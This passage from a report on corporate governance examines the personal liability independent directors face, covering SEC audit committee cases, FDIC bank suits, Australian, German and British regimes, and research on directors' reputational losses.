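According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Shirley Kiang* (2014), Kiang asked only the chief executive, Dickson Lee, about the woman's claims. Lee told her that the woman was lying to get money. After the woman sent Kiang the email in which she had refused the job, Lee admitted that he had used her name without permission. He told Kiang to keep this from the board and the public because the share price would otherwise fall.

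In August, Kiang signed an annual report in which two officers, one of them Lee, certified that they had told the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud involving management. The SEC found that she knew or should have known that the certification was false, and that she caused L&L's violation by signing the report. This charge requires the least culpable state of mind of any in the table, but Kiang was far more than careless, because the chief executive himself had told her the truth.

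AgFeed raised hogs in the United States and China. Its Chinese managers recorded sales of hogs that did not exist, then wrote some of them off by reporting that they had died. The fraud inflated the company's revenue by about $239 million over three and a half years.

Ivan Gothner, who chaired the audit committee, played no part in the original fraud. The SEC (2014) alleged that he learned of it in May 2011, when a senior manager reported that the hog business kept two sets of accounts. A former director advised him to hire professional investigators, guided by outside lawyers, because there was "not just smoke but fire". Gothner sent members of management to China instead. By early June he had a memo from the company's lawyer in China confirming the fraud. A USB drive held part of both sets of accounts.

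According to the SEC, Gothner withheld the memo and the drive from the auditors and from the new chief financial officer, who had to certify the accounts. He also falsely told the company's disclosure lawyer that an outside firm was examining the drive. AgFeed was trying to raise money for acquisitions at the time, and Gothner stood to receive shares and an executive position if its plans succeeded. The SEC charged him with fraud and with helping the company commit it.

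He is an awkward example of an independent director because in July 2011 he became AgFeed's vice-chairman, responsible for fundraising and investor relations, and he helped write several of the misleading announcements.

Grainne Coen chaired the audit committee at Kubient, which made software to detect fraud in online advertising. The SEC's *Paul D. Roberts, Joshua A. Weiss, and Grainne M. Coen* (2024) alleges that the chief executive, Roberts, fabricated reports of successful tests so that Kubient could record $1.3 million in revenue, nearly all it had before it went public. Coen and the chief financial officer, Weiss, allegedly discovered during a second share sale that nobody had run the tests. Instead of investigating, both allegedly made false statements about the revenue and lied to the auditor. The two share sales raised about $33 million.

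The SEC charged Coen with fraud, misleading the auditor, and aiding the company's false reporting. Fenwick's *SEC Charges AI Co. Audit Cmte. Chair with Failing to Adequately Investigate* points out that her signature on the company's filings was another source of liability. If the SEC is right about when Coen learned of the original wrongdoing, she has the weakest connection to it, but a director who discovers a fraud late can still commit a new one by hiding it.

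### What the directors paid

The six directors in the first four cases settled without admitting the SEC's allegations. Raval's settlement terms come from Ropes & Gray's *A Cautionary Tale for Audit Committee Chairs* (2010), those of the DHB directors from the SEC's *Jerome Krantz, Cary Chasin, and Gary Nadelman* (2011), and Gothner's from the *Final Judgment as to Defendant K. Ivan Gothner*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee.

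| Director | Company | Civil penalty | Repayment with interest | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raval | InfoGroup | $50,000 | None | Five-year bar |
| Chasin | DHB | $100,000 | $105,723 | Permanent bar |
| Krantz | DHB | $100,000 | $396,464 | Permanent bar |
| Nadelman | DHB | $100,000 | $866,935 | Permanent bar |
| Kiang | L&L Energy | None | None | Permanent ban on signing certain filings |
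| Gothner | AgFeed | $75,000 | None | No bar |

The table omits Coen because her case appears to be unresolved. In July 2026 the SEC said that the litigation was continuing when it announced a settlement with Kubient's former chief financial officer, who accepted a $30,000 penalty and a three-year bar (*Joshua A. Weiss*, 2026).

The penalties were small, totaling $425,000 for the six directors, or about $71,000 each on average. The three DHB directors owed larger sums, but 82 percent of that money was repayment. Repayment takes away a director's gain, so it puts little pressure on a director who has no improper gain to lose. Such a director would have owed no more than $100,000 in any of these cases.

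Kiang did not have to pay anything, possibly because she signed the report in 2009, a year before Congress let the SEC fine someone in her position without going to court. She is banned from signing any filing that contains a certification required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which includes every annual report. Woodruff Sawyer, an insurance broker, thought this effectively ended her career. That may be too strong, since only a majority of a board has to sign an annual report, but few companies would want a director who can't sign one.

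A bar on serving as a director can easily cost more than the penalty, because someone who sits on three boards loses the fees from all three and probably can't get another seat while the bar lasts.

The sums are also an unreliable guide to how badly each director behaved. The allegations against Gothner seem worse than those against Raval, who had no financial motive and did not know the full extent of Gupta's spending. But Raval settled on the day the SEC charged him and received a five-year bar, while Gothner fought for about three years and avoided a bar. Gothner's final injunctions also did not cover section 10(b), the main fraud provision. They covered a part of section 17(a) that requires only negligence, and aiding the company's reporting violations. The SEC may have doubted it could prove fraud, or preferred a modest settlement to a trial.

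### Who may reimburse an SEC penalty

SEC penalties are harder to pass on to an insurer than derivative settlements. Before settling with a director, the SEC normally requires a written promise not to seek or accept reimbursement of the penalty from anyone, including the company or an insurer. The director usually makes this promise in a separate signed consent. Gothner's judgment does not mention indemnification or insurance.

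The promise not to seek indemnification matters because Delaware lets companies indemnify directors for fines in suits brought by outsiders, so the company could often pay. D&O policies vary, but many exclude fines and penalties. They are also unlikely to cover repayment of improper profits, since returning money the director had no right to may not count as a loss.

The judgment against Gothner also prevents him from escaping the penalty through bankruptcy. If investors win damages from him over the same events, he can't use his payment to the SEC to seek a reduction in those damages. The court said it imposed this second restriction to preserve the penalty's "deterrent effect."

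SEC penalties are therefore probably among the few sums that independent directors pay out of their own pockets. The company or its D&O insurer can usually cover their legal costs. Three years of litigation can cost far more than $75,000, so even in these cases others may pay most of the total.

### How rare the cases are

There appears to be no published count of the audit committee members the SEC has charged, but a rough estimate is possible. If about 4,000 listed companies each have a three-member audit committee, there are 12,000 seats, or 180,000 seat-years between 2010 and 2024. The SEC charged seven people in the five cases, or one for every 26,000 years of service. The five cases are not a complete list, so the true risk is higher. But even if the SEC had charged ten times as many people, a committee member's chance of being charged would be about one in 2,600 a year.

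The SEC brought 313 new enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025, the lowest figure in a decade, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*. It must therefore have brought at least 3,130 over those ten years, and only one of the five cases, Kubient, falls within that period. However, most of the SEC's work doesn't concern company accounts, so this comparison makes directors look safer than one with accounting cases alone would. JD Supra's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* describes a narrower annual survey, but it counts enforcement actions, and one action can name a company and several individuals.

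The risk has probably declined recently. New actions fell 27 percent from 2024 to 2025, and the SEC's new leadership began only four in 2025 against public companies or their subsidiaries. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that David Woodcock became enforcement director in May 2026. He started his career as an auditor and once led the SEC's task force on financial reporting and audits, so he knows this kind of case well. He may bring more such cases against directors, but it is too early to tell.

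### Good committees or a lenient regulator?

One possible explanation for the small number of cases is that audit committee members seldom commit misconduct this serious. A chair who receives an email alleging fraud can hire a law firm at the company's expense, tell the auditor and inform the board, which removes most of the basis for a charge. Raval, Kiang and Gothner each had this option and, according to the SEC, did not take it. Most people in their position presumably would, although nobody counts the warnings that committees handle properly.

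The other explanation is that the SEC leaves passive directors alone, and its officials have come close to saying so. When the SEC charged the DHB directors, its enforcement director, Robert Khuzami, promised not to "second-guess the good-faith efforts of directors" (SEC, 2011). Eric Bustillo, who ran its Miami office, said in the same press release that the SEC would pursue those who "completely abdicate" their duties. A director who attends the meetings and reads the papers but asks no useful questions has not completely abdicated those duties.

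In March 2014, the SEC acted against Gothner and Kiang within three weeks of each other. WilmerHale's *SEC Charges Audit Committee Chair and Others in Accounting Fraud Case* attributed the AgFeed case to a declared plan to charge audit committee members. Even under that plan, the SEC chose two directors who had learned about specific wrongdoing and hidden it. It used the "should have known" standard against Kiang, who had heard the truth from the chief executive, although it could have used that standard against a merely careless director.

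Both explanations are probably right, but the second better explains the pattern. If the SEC regularly pursued inattentive committees, some of the seven defendants should have been directors whom nobody had warned, but all seven had been warned. Six allegedly signed false annual reports, and Gothner helped to write false announcements. Seven people are a small sample, and lawyers write most about the striking cases, so a few charges against careless directors could have gone unnoticed, but it would take many such charges to change this conclusion.

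The SEC's restraint is easy to defend, since a part-time director can't check every figure. But it means a director risks liability mainly after receiving a warning, which gives a cynical director a reason to avoid warnings. Federal rules make this harder in accounting by requiring the audit committee to have a channel for employees' complaints, but no general federal rule requires a board committee to hear complaints about unsafe products.

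## Where directors are fined, barred or made to bear part of the loss

American investors often sue outside directors, and the company or its insurer pays. Investors in most other rich countries seldom sue them. *Outside Directors, Liability Risk and Corporate Governance* (Cheffins, Black and Klausner, 2005) compared the United States with Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan. The laws differed, but in all seven countries outside directors of public companies hardly ever paid damages, fines or legal costs themselves.

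In Germany, for example, investors can't bring an American-style class action, and a claimant who loses must pay the defendants' legal costs, so investors have little reason to sue a part-time director as well as richer defendants who are more clearly at fault. Regulators and prosecutors could have pursued these directors instead, but they rarely acted against people outside management.

Most of the exceptions came when whoever controlled the case cared more about "sending a message" to directors than about recovering money cheaply. Public officials are freer to do this than investors are. The United States, Australia and Britain have given officials powers they can use for this purpose, while German law on insurance requires part of the loss to be borne personally.

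### American bank regulators

Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, the agency that supervises a bank can fine a director for breaking banking rules, for reckless "unsafe or unsound" practices or for breaching a fiduciary duty. Depending on the bank, that agency is the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). These regulators can act against a director without finding a misleading statement, which the SEC usually needs.

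The maximum fine depends on the conduct. Congress set these daily limits, which have since more than doubled with inflation:

| Conduct | Original maximum per day |
|---|---|
| Breaking a law, regulation or regulator's order | $5,000 |
| Breaking a rule, recklessly following an unsafe practice or breaching a fiduciary duty, as part of a pattern or with more than a minimal loss or some personal gain | $25,000 |
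| Doing any of these knowingly and causing a substantial loss or making a substantial gain | $1 million |

The agency can also remove a director and ban that person from the banking industry. To do so, it must show misconduct, harm to the bank or a gain to the director, and either dishonesty or a "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety.

FDIC rules forbid a bank to reimburse a director for these fines or to buy insurance that covers them. In 2013 the FDIC told banks that their policies could not include this cover even if the directors paid for it. The bank's insurance may still pay for lawyers and for any money the director has to return to the bank. The rules apply to banks and their holding companies, so their wording does not stop a director from buying a separate policy.

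Large fines have mostly gone to executives. After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's former chief executive, John Stumpf, agreed in 2020 to pay $17.5 million and never work in banking again. The Federal Reserve sent the bank's former lead independent director, Stephen Sanger, a public letter criticising his oversight but did not fine him. Regulators have fined entire boards of small banks, including the outside directors, but usually only thousands of dollars each.

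### The FDIC's suits after a bank fails

When a bank fails, the FDIC normally becomes its receiver and takes over its legal claims, including those against its directors. It doesn't have to show demand futility. Federal law also lets it sue for gross negligence even if state law or the bank's charter would protect the directors, so the exculpation clauses that defeat many Delaware suits don't stop it. If state law holds directors liable for ordinary negligence, the FDIC can sue for that too.

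Suits against the directors of failed banks are common by the standards of director liability. *Legal Claims and Administrative Enforcement Proceedings*, an FDIC staff study (Arni, Butler and colleagues, 2022), reports claims against the directors or officers of 207 of the 539 banks that failed between 2007 and 2020. The FDIC filed 111 lawsuits and recovered about $1.33 billion.

Insurers paid most of it. Some had argued that their policies excluded the FDIC's claims because the policies did not cover suits by one insured person against another, and the FDIC was now acting for the bank. They generally lost, except for one insurer whose exclusion expressly named receivers. Arni and colleagues report that directors and officers contributed more than $114 million of their own money, or about 9 percent of the total. In 2020, people connected with R-G Premier Bank personally paid $20.8 million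 of a $28.8 million settlement.

The study does not separate outside directors from executives, so it is hard to say how much of the $114 million came from outside directors. By October 2015, the FDIC had sued 826 directors and officers, according to *FDIC-R Professional Liability Lawsuits*. Divided evenly among them, $114 million would be about $138,000 each. The true average is probably lower, because the FDIC also settled with people it never sued. The R-G Premier settlement suggests that a few people paid a large share.

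Outside directors have been sued over bank failures. Bank Director counted twelve among the defendants in a $40 million suit over Haven Trust, a failed bank accused of making bad property loans and improper loans to insiders. The FDIC says it distinguishes between inside and outside directors when it decides whom to sue. JD Supra reports that in some cases the agency sued only the directors who sat on the bank's loan committee, so committee work can increase a director's risk of being sued.

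The FDIC won $5 million in a jury trial against members of the loan committee of Buckhead Community Bank, in Georgia, who had approved poorly checked property loans. An appeals court held them jointly and severally liable, so the FDIC could collect the full amount from any of them. By the end of 2020, the FDIC had concluded 204 cases against directors or officers, and this was one of only three that ended in a verdict.

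Like a shareholder's lawyer, the FDIC considers how much insurance is available, because it sues only when it expects to recover more than the case will cost. Bank failures come in waves. *Professional Liability Annual Report for 2025* (Coates, 2026) records just two small failures that year, $4.4 million recovered from directors and officers, and one pending lawsuit against them.

### Silicon Valley Bank

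That lawsuit is presumably the one over Silicon Valley Bank, which had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insured limit. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023 customers tried to withdraw nearly all their money within about a day, and regulators closed the bank.

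The FDIC sued six former officers and eleven former directors on January 16, 2025. The D&O Diary's *FDIC Files Liability Action Against Former SVB Executives* (2025) sets out the three decisions it attacks:

- buying too many long-term bonds in 2021 in pursuit of higher returns (seven of the directors)
- ending the hedges that protected part of the portfolio against rising rates (the same seven)
- paying a $294 million dividend to the parent company in December 2022, less than three months before the collapse (ten of the directors).

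The complaint alleges gross negligence and breach of fiduciary duty against all the defendants, but ordinary negligence against only the officers. California law probably explains the difference. Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026) reports that a federal judge in a related case ruled that officers can be liable for ordinary negligence, while the business judgment rule protects directors.

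On October 23, 2025, Judge Noël Wise let the FDIC's suit against Silicon Valley Bank's former executives and board members proceed, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-SVB Executives Must Face FDIC Lawsuit Over Bank's Failure* (2025) reports. The suit was still pending around the start of September 2026, with no reported settlement or trial.

By then the FDIC had won the related case, in which the parent company's successor, a trust, sought to recover $1.71 billion. After a 12-day trial, Judge Beth Labson Freeman found that executives had negligently taken excessive risks with the board's encouragement, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Blocks SVB Parent From Shifting $1.71 Billion Loss to FDIC*. Law360's *Judge Says Risky Investments Wipe SVB's $1.7B FDIC Claim* reports that the parent's investment strategy cost the bank more than $5 billion. The judge held the trust responsible for the officers' conduct,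 so she did not decide whether the outside directors were grossly negligent.

Even if the FDIC wins against them, it can collect only a fraction of the bank's losses. The bank had about $210 million of D&O insurance, roughly 4 percent of $5 billion, and The D&O Diary notes that other lawsuits had already used up part of it. The shortfall gives the FDIC a reason to ask for personal contributions, as it did after earlier failures, despite the usual pressure to settle within the policy limit.

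### Australia: fines for carelessness

Australia goes further than the United States by letting a regulator take directors of any company to court for carelessness. Section 180 of the Corporations Act requires directors and officers to use the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) can ask a court to declare a breach, impose a fine and ban the person from managing companies. It doesn't have to prove bad faith. The maximum fine for each breach was A$200,000 until 2019, when Parliament raised it to at least A$1.05 million.

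A company may not reimburse a director for such a fine. The Act also stops it from paying for insurance against wilful breaches and misuse of position, but not against carelessness. Whether an insurer will pay the fine depends on the policy and on whether a court would enforce that part of it.

In the early 2000s, under a chairman keen on prominent cases, ASIC won penalties against three outside directors in separate proceedings. Cheffins and colleagues treat Australia as the country where officials were most willing to pursue outside directors, but doubted this would last, since the chairman's successor seemed more conciliatory. ASIC's three largest cases against independent directors since then had very different results.

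James Hardie, a building products maker, set up a foundation in 2001 to compensate people harmed by its asbestos. It told the stock exchange that the foundation had enough money for all legitimate claims. The foundation turned out to be more than A$1 billion short. According to the minutes, the board had approved a draft of the announcement. The seven non-executive directors disputed this, but in 2012 Australia's High Court accepted the minutes and found them in breach. The trial judge had fined each of them A$30,000 and banned them for five years. An appeal court then cut the fines to A$25,000 or less and the bans to about two years.

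The directors of Centro, a shopping centre owner, approved accounts in 2007 that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on the finance staff and the auditor. In 2011 the Federal Court held that the directors should have noticed the error themselves, since they knew about the debts and had the accounts in front of them. But the court did not fine or ban the six non-executives, because it considered the publicity and the declaration that they had broken the law to be enough.

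The Star Entertainment case is closer to a pure failure of oversight. ASIC accused eleven of the casino operator's former directors and officers, including seven non-executives, of mishandling the risk of money laundering and other crime. Joe Longo, who chaired ASIC, called it a case the regulator "had to take on", according to Ashurst.

On March 5, 2026, the Federal Court dismissed ASIC's claims against all seven non-executive directors of The Star. It upheld four of ASIC's seven allegations against Matthias Bekier, the former chief executive, and all three against Paula Martin, the former chief legal and risk officer (Hanrahan, 2026, *ASIC and The Star*). Two other executives had already admitted breaches.

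| Former Star director or officer | Fine | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bekier, chief executive | A$700,000 | Six years |
| Paula Martin, chief legal and risk officer | A$400,000 | Seven years |
| Gregory Hawkins, chief casino officer | A$180,000 | 18 months |
| Harry Theodore, chief financial officer | A$60,000 | Nine months |
| Seven non-executive directors | None | None |

The court set the penalties for Bekier and Martin in June 2026, and both appealed on July 14. ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* quotes Justice Michael Lee's finding that Martin knew of "alarming information" about an overseas business that brought gamblers to the casino. She was required to report it to the board but did not.

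Her silence hurt her but helped the directors, because a court judges directors on the information reasonably available to them at the time, as HopgoodGanim's *High stakes governance* explains. Seah and Marazita add that directors may rely on managers but must actively question what they hear. ASIC did not prove that any of the seven directors breached that duty.

Across the three cases, ASIC sued twenty non-executives. Courts found thirteen in breach and fined seven, none more than A$25,000 after the appeals. The thirteen had approved a document that was wrong, so ASIC could prove its case largely from the document and what the directors already knew. At Star, ASIC had to prove that the directors should have discovered what managers were not telling them. A law against carelessness is easier to break than Delaware's bad-faith test, but proving that directors should have discovered a problem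 is about as hard under either.

### Germany's compulsory deductible

German companies have two boards. The management board runs the company, and a supervisory board of non-executives appoints and monitors it. Members of both boards owe the company the care of a diligent businessperson, and the company can claim damages from them if they are careless.

Since 2009, a German stock corporation that buys D&O insurance for its management board must make each member bear part of any loss. Under section 93 of the Stock Corporation Act, the deductible must be at least 10 percent of the damage, up to a ceiling of at least one and a half times the member's fixed annual pay. An executive with fixed pay of €1 million who caused a €50 million loss would owe €5 million at 10 percent, but the ceiling could reduce that to €1.5 million.

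The law restricts only the policy that the company buys, so executives can buy their own policy to cover the deductible. German insurers began selling such policies soon after the law passed, and lawyers describe them as common, though there appears to be no public count of how many executives have one. An executive with such a policy loses only the premium, or nothing if the company quietly raises the executive's pay to cover it.

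The law also assigns no regulator to make executives pay. The deductible matters only if the company claims damages, and the supervisory board normally decides whether to do so. Its members may hesitate to start a case that could reveal how badly they supervised the executive.

Some claims are large. In 2021 Volkswagen settled with former executives over its cheating on diesel emissions tests. Its former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, agreed to pay €11.2 million, three other former executives about €6.6 million between them, and insurers about €270 million. The executives' share was about 6 percent of the total, but it was negotiated, so it is weak evidence that the compulsory deductible works. Some shareholders later challenged the vote approving the settlement.

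Section 116 of the Act gives supervisory board members much the same duties as managers but expressly exempts them from the deductible. For about a decade, Germany's corporate governance code recommended that companies impose one on them anyway, but it dropped the recommendation in its 2020 version.

The exemption makes some sense because the 2009 law was mainly about executives' pay, and supervisory board members work part-time for much less. When Cheffins and colleagues wrote, members at listed companies earned between €5,000 and €102,000 a year, and employee representatives had to give most of theirs to a trade union foundation. A ceiling of one and a half times annual pay would have been between €7,500 and €153,000.

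Low caps on damages also discourage private claimants. In 2004 the German government proposed letting investors sue directors for careless public statements, with damages limited to four years of the director's income. Even for the best-paid supervisory board member, that would have been about €408,000. Cheffins and colleagues thought this was too little to make it worth adding supervisory board members to a suit. The proposal did not become law.

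German supervisory board members have occasionally faced serious claims. An insolvency administrator won a suit for 5 million marks against one member. Prosecutors also charged two members of the supervisory board of the telecoms company Mannesmann over some $60 million in bonuses approved after Vodafone took it over in 2000. A court acquitted them in 2004, but a higher court ordered a retrial. The case ended in 2006 without a conviction after the defendants agreed to pay, with €3.2 million coming from Josef Ackermann, then chief executive of Deutsche Bank. The charges concerned the board's own decision rather than a failure to notice wrongdoing.

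### Britain: bans and named responsibilities

British law relies more on banning directors than on making them pay. Under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, a court must ban a director of an insolvent company for between two and fifteen years if the director's conduct shows they are unfit. The Insolvency Service, a government agency, investigates and brings most of the cases. Many directors avoid a trial by signing an undertaking that has the same effect as a ban.

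The agency secures about a thousand bans a year, far more than are imposed under any other regime described here. Nearly all involve small companies whose directors also run them. The agency's largest recent attempt to ban independent directors came after Carillion, a construction and services company, collapsed in January 2018 owing about £7 billion. In 2021 the government sought bans for eight former directors, five of them non-executives.

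Three executives accepted bans of eight, eleven and twelve and a half years. In October 2023, shortly before the trial, the government dropped its case against all five non-executives, so only the executives lost their careers, as at Star.

Banks face a separate regime, which Britain introduced in 2016 after a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis. Each senior manager must have a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove the failure. Parliament had originally voted to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but abandoned that plan in 2016.

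The regime covers some non-executives by role:

- the chair of the board
- the chairs of the risk, audit, remuneration and nomination committees
- the senior independent director, who among other things leads the board's assessment of its chair.

Other non-executives do not need approval as senior managers, although basic conduct rules apply to them. An ordinary member of the risk committee therefore carries much less personal responsibility than its chair.

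Britain's insurance ban is broader than the American one. FCA rules bar regulated firms from paying an individual's FCA fine or arranging insurance against it. They also bar regulated insurers from selling such cover or paying out under it, so a manager can't easily turn to a private policy as a German executive can.

When TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, many could not use their accounts. The FCA and PRA fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also used the regime to fine Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not properly checking whether the main supplier was ready, although he had not lied or hidden anything. An American independent director who accepted a weak assurance in the same way would have little to fear from a Caremark claim or the SEC.

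But Abarca was an executive. No chair or committee chair appears to have been fined under the regime for poor oversight. Good performance might partly explain this, as might the difficulty of proving what a part-time chair should have done. The regime covers only a few thousand people in such roles, and most bank failures since 2016 have been small, so the record is too limited to show that non-executives are safe from fines.

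### What still reaches an independent director

Some of these rules fail because they let another party pay in the director's place. Others prevent this but seldom affect people outside management.

| Rule | Can someone else bear the loss? | What has happened to non-executives |
|---|---|---|
| American bank fines | The bank can't pay or insure them | Mostly small fines at small banks |
| FDIC damages suits | Yes, up to the insurance limit | Some sued; their share of personal payments is unknown |
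| Australian fines | The company can't; an insurer perhaps can | Seven fined at James Hardie, none at Centro or Star |
| German deductible | Yes, through a private policy | Supervisory boards exempt |
| British disqualification | No | Government dropped the Carillion case |
| British senior manager fines | No | Apparently none for poor oversight |

Insurance comes closest to cancelling the German deductible, because a director with a private policy can pay an annual premium instead of millions of euros. Directors of American banks could also buy their own cover against fines, though the fines that outside directors usually face may be too small to justify it.

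Cheffins and colleagues' clearest finding was that directors rarely pay personally, because the company or its insurer pays for them. Bans are an exception, since no insurer can serve one for a director. Fines are an exception only where the law stops both the company and the insurer from paying, as the rules of Britain's financial regulators do. The FDIC's suits are a partial exception, having led to personal payments of a size that shareholder suits almost never produce, mainly because the bank has failed and its insurance may not cover the claim.

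A ban or an uninsurable fine still has to be imposed on the right person, and at Star and Carillion only executives were sanctioned. In Australia, the directors who lost their cases had usually approved something specific, such as an announcement or a set of accounts. Boards that leave more to their managers sign fewer such documents.

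## Whether the threat of liability changes what directors do

Independent directors seldom pay damages or fines, but fear of a lawsuit or a damaged reputation might still make them careful. Some researchers test this by following directors after a company fails, to see how the failure affects them. Others compare companies before and after a change in the law, to see whether boards behave differently or different people agree to serve. Most of the evidence concerns false financial accounts, because these leave public records that researchers can count.

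### Board seats lost after an accounting failure

A company restates its accounts when it admits that earlier figures were wrong. Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, studied 409 American companies that announced restatements between 1997 and 2001. At the 264 companies that had overstated their earnings, 48 percent of outside directors left the board within three years. At companies in the same industry with similar performance but no restatement, 33 percent left. After technical restatements, such as those that follow a new accounting rule, about 18 percent left.

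Directors of the companies that had overstated earnings also lost seats on other listed companies' boards. The average number of these seats fell from 1.28 to 0.97, about twice the decline among directors of the matched companies. An additional six quarters of misstatement was associated with a loss of 0.36 other seats for a member of the audit committee, compared with 0.18 for other outside directors.

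Directors at the restating companies lost about 0.3 more board seats on average than the matched directors, split evenly between their own board and other boards. Dasgupta, Shao and Xia (2025), in *Paying for Failure*, cite an estimate that directors' pay at listed companies had reached $342,030 by 2020. As a rough estimate, the average director at a restating company would therefore lose about $100,000 a year until they found another seat, as much as the largest civil penalty in the SEC's audit committee cases. Most directors lose nothing, however, while a few lose several seats.

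It is hard to tell how much of this is punishment, because a director may resign to escape the work of repairing a troubled company. Srinivasan could not rule that out. In a dissertation on restatements between 1997 and 2003, Pozner found that outside directors were more likely to leave boards with more independent members, and took this as a sign that they left by choice. Srinivasan's sample excludes 187 companies that stopped filing reports because they had merged or left the stock exchange. Some of the worst failures were probably among them, so the true losses could be larger.

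*Financial fraud, director reputation, and shareholder wealth* (Fich and Shivdasani, 2007) examines companies that shareholders sued for fraud between 1998 and 2002. Three years later, 83 percent of the directors were still on the sued company's board, which was about normal. But they held significantly fewer seats on other boards, especially if the alleged fraud was serious or they had been responsible for watching for fraud. When such a director left another company's board, that company's value tended to rise. Investors apparently welcomed the departure, although this doesn't show who decided on it.

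Amanda Cowen and Jeremy Marcel studied this choice from the other companies' side by tracking the outside board seats of directors at 63 companies that had come under pressure to restate their results downwards. According to The Psychologist, boards dismissed compromised directors from an average of 28 percent of these seats, close to the quarter lost in Srinivasan's sample.

### The directors whom shareholders sue

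When shareholders sue a company for fraud, they leave most of its independent directors out of the suit. Brochet and Srinivasan (2013), in *Accountability of independent directors*, examined 921 securities lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2010 against large and medium-sized American companies. Plaintiffs had named 11 percent of the independent directors as defendants. The study compared the named directors with colleagues on the same boards and with directors of similar companies that nobody had sued.

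| | Named in the suit | Colleagues not named | Directors of similar companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading voting adviser opposed re-election | 23.9% | 7.3% | 5.8% |
| Shareholders' votes withheld | 10.5% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| Left the board by the second annual meeting | 22.4% | 13.3% | 15.2% |

Many large investors follow the recommendations of the voting adviser, Institutional Shareholder Services, so its opposition matters, but the average director named in a suit still won almost 90 percent of the vote. Some of the difference in departures has other causes. After allowing for age, audit committee service and similar factors, Brochet and Srinivasan estimate that being named raised the chance of leaving by 3.6 percentage points, and that the increase came from suits that settled rather than those a court dismissed.

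They also repeated their tests on lawsuits from 1998 to 2002 and, like Fich and Shivdasani, found no unusual turnover across the sued companies' boards. Departures rose after 2002, the year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The two studies therefore disagree about the sued company's own board mostly because they cover different years.

These penalties can encourage good oversight only if they fall on the directors who oversaw badly. Plaintiffs named audit committee members only slightly more often than other directors. Directors who sold shares during the alleged fraud were also more likely to be defendants, even when their sales looked routine. Yet plaintiffs were less likely to name independent directors in cases serious enough that the SEC also acted.

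Bargaining partly explains which directors are named as defendants. Plaintiffs' lawyers told Brochet and Srinivasan that named directors press management to settle sooner and for more. Each additional named director was associated with a settlement about 9 percent larger, after adjusting for several measures of the case's seriousness. Directors who expect lawyers to choose defendants partly for leverage have less reason to think that careful work will keep them from being named.

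Directors named as defendants lost no more seats at other companies than their unnamed colleagues did, and shareholders at those companies did not vote against them. Other companies seem to penalize directors for having served on a sued company's board, without looking closely at what each director did there.

### Pollution, recalls and cyberattacks

Directors' losses differ when the failure does not involve the accounts. Dasgupta and colleagues compared non-executive directors at companies that had major environmental fines, product recalls, cyberattacks or accounting misstatements with those at companies that had no such incidents. Pay fell for the whole board after an environmental fine or a recall. After a misstatement, it fell only for members of the audit and nominating committees. It did not change after a cyberattack, perhaps because shareholders saw the company as the victim.

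Shareholders were no more likely to vote against directors after the environmental fines, and directors were no more likely to leave. An earlier study by Deng, Feng and Masulis found more votes against directors after environmental and social incidents. Dasgupta and colleagues think the results differ because that study used incidents that made international news, while most American environmental fines concern local breaches.

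The companies' emissions of harmful chemicals also fell after the fines. That could be because the Environmental Protection Agency was watching them. But emissions also fell at companies that had not broken the rules and only shared a director with one that had. The fine itself is a less obvious explanation for this second drop, although the effect was strongest when the two companies were in the same industry, where managers would have heard about the case anyway.

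Pay cuts are also a strange punishment, because boards set their own pay. A board may accept a modest reduction to avoid a fight with shareholders over something larger. The study is still the closest available evidence on directors who oversee safety, and it suggests that they are less likely to lose their seats than directors who oversee accounts.

Reputation can affect directors' work before anything goes wrong. *Reputation Incentives of Independent Directors* (2013) cites a survey in which directors ranked damage to their reputation as their greatest non-financial risk. Ronald Masulis and Shawn Mobbs find that companies do better when more of their independent directors consider their seat on that board one of their most valuable. They conclude that directors with several seats put more effort into the boards that do most for their reputation. A busy director may therefore pay less attention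 to a small company with a serious safety problem than to a famous company without one.

### Nevada's two experiments

In 2001 Nevada sharply limited the personal liability of directors and officers. Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, compared changes at Nevada companies after the law with changes at companies elsewhere over the same period. The Nevada companies fell in value, and the fall was largest at those whose investors already had little protection. Chief executives' pay, which boards control, became less closely tied to performance at the Nevada companies.

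Donelson and Yust also found worse operating performance and more restatements caused by error. The errors are the most relevant result, because careful oversight should catch honest mistakes. But the law protected executives as well as directors, so managers who no longer feared a lawsuit might have become careless while the independent directors worked as hard as before.

Eldar (2018), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value*, finds instead that Nevada law did not reduce the value of companies that chose to incorporate there, and may have raised it for small companies whose insiders owned many of the shares. Lawsuits and takeovers might do such companies more harm than good. Both results can be true if the law hurt companies that were already in Nevada when it changed, but suited those that later picked the state for its rules. In that case, the 2001 results would be weak evidence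 about companies that choose low liability for themselves.

Nevada changed its law again in 2017 to make clear that directors need not put shareholders first and to give directors more protection from shareholder suits. *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy* (Bennett, Stulz and Wang, 2026) compares the same companies before and after the change. According to a Cato Institute summary, the share of independent directors fell, more relatives of executives joined boards, and directors' attendance at meetings dropped.

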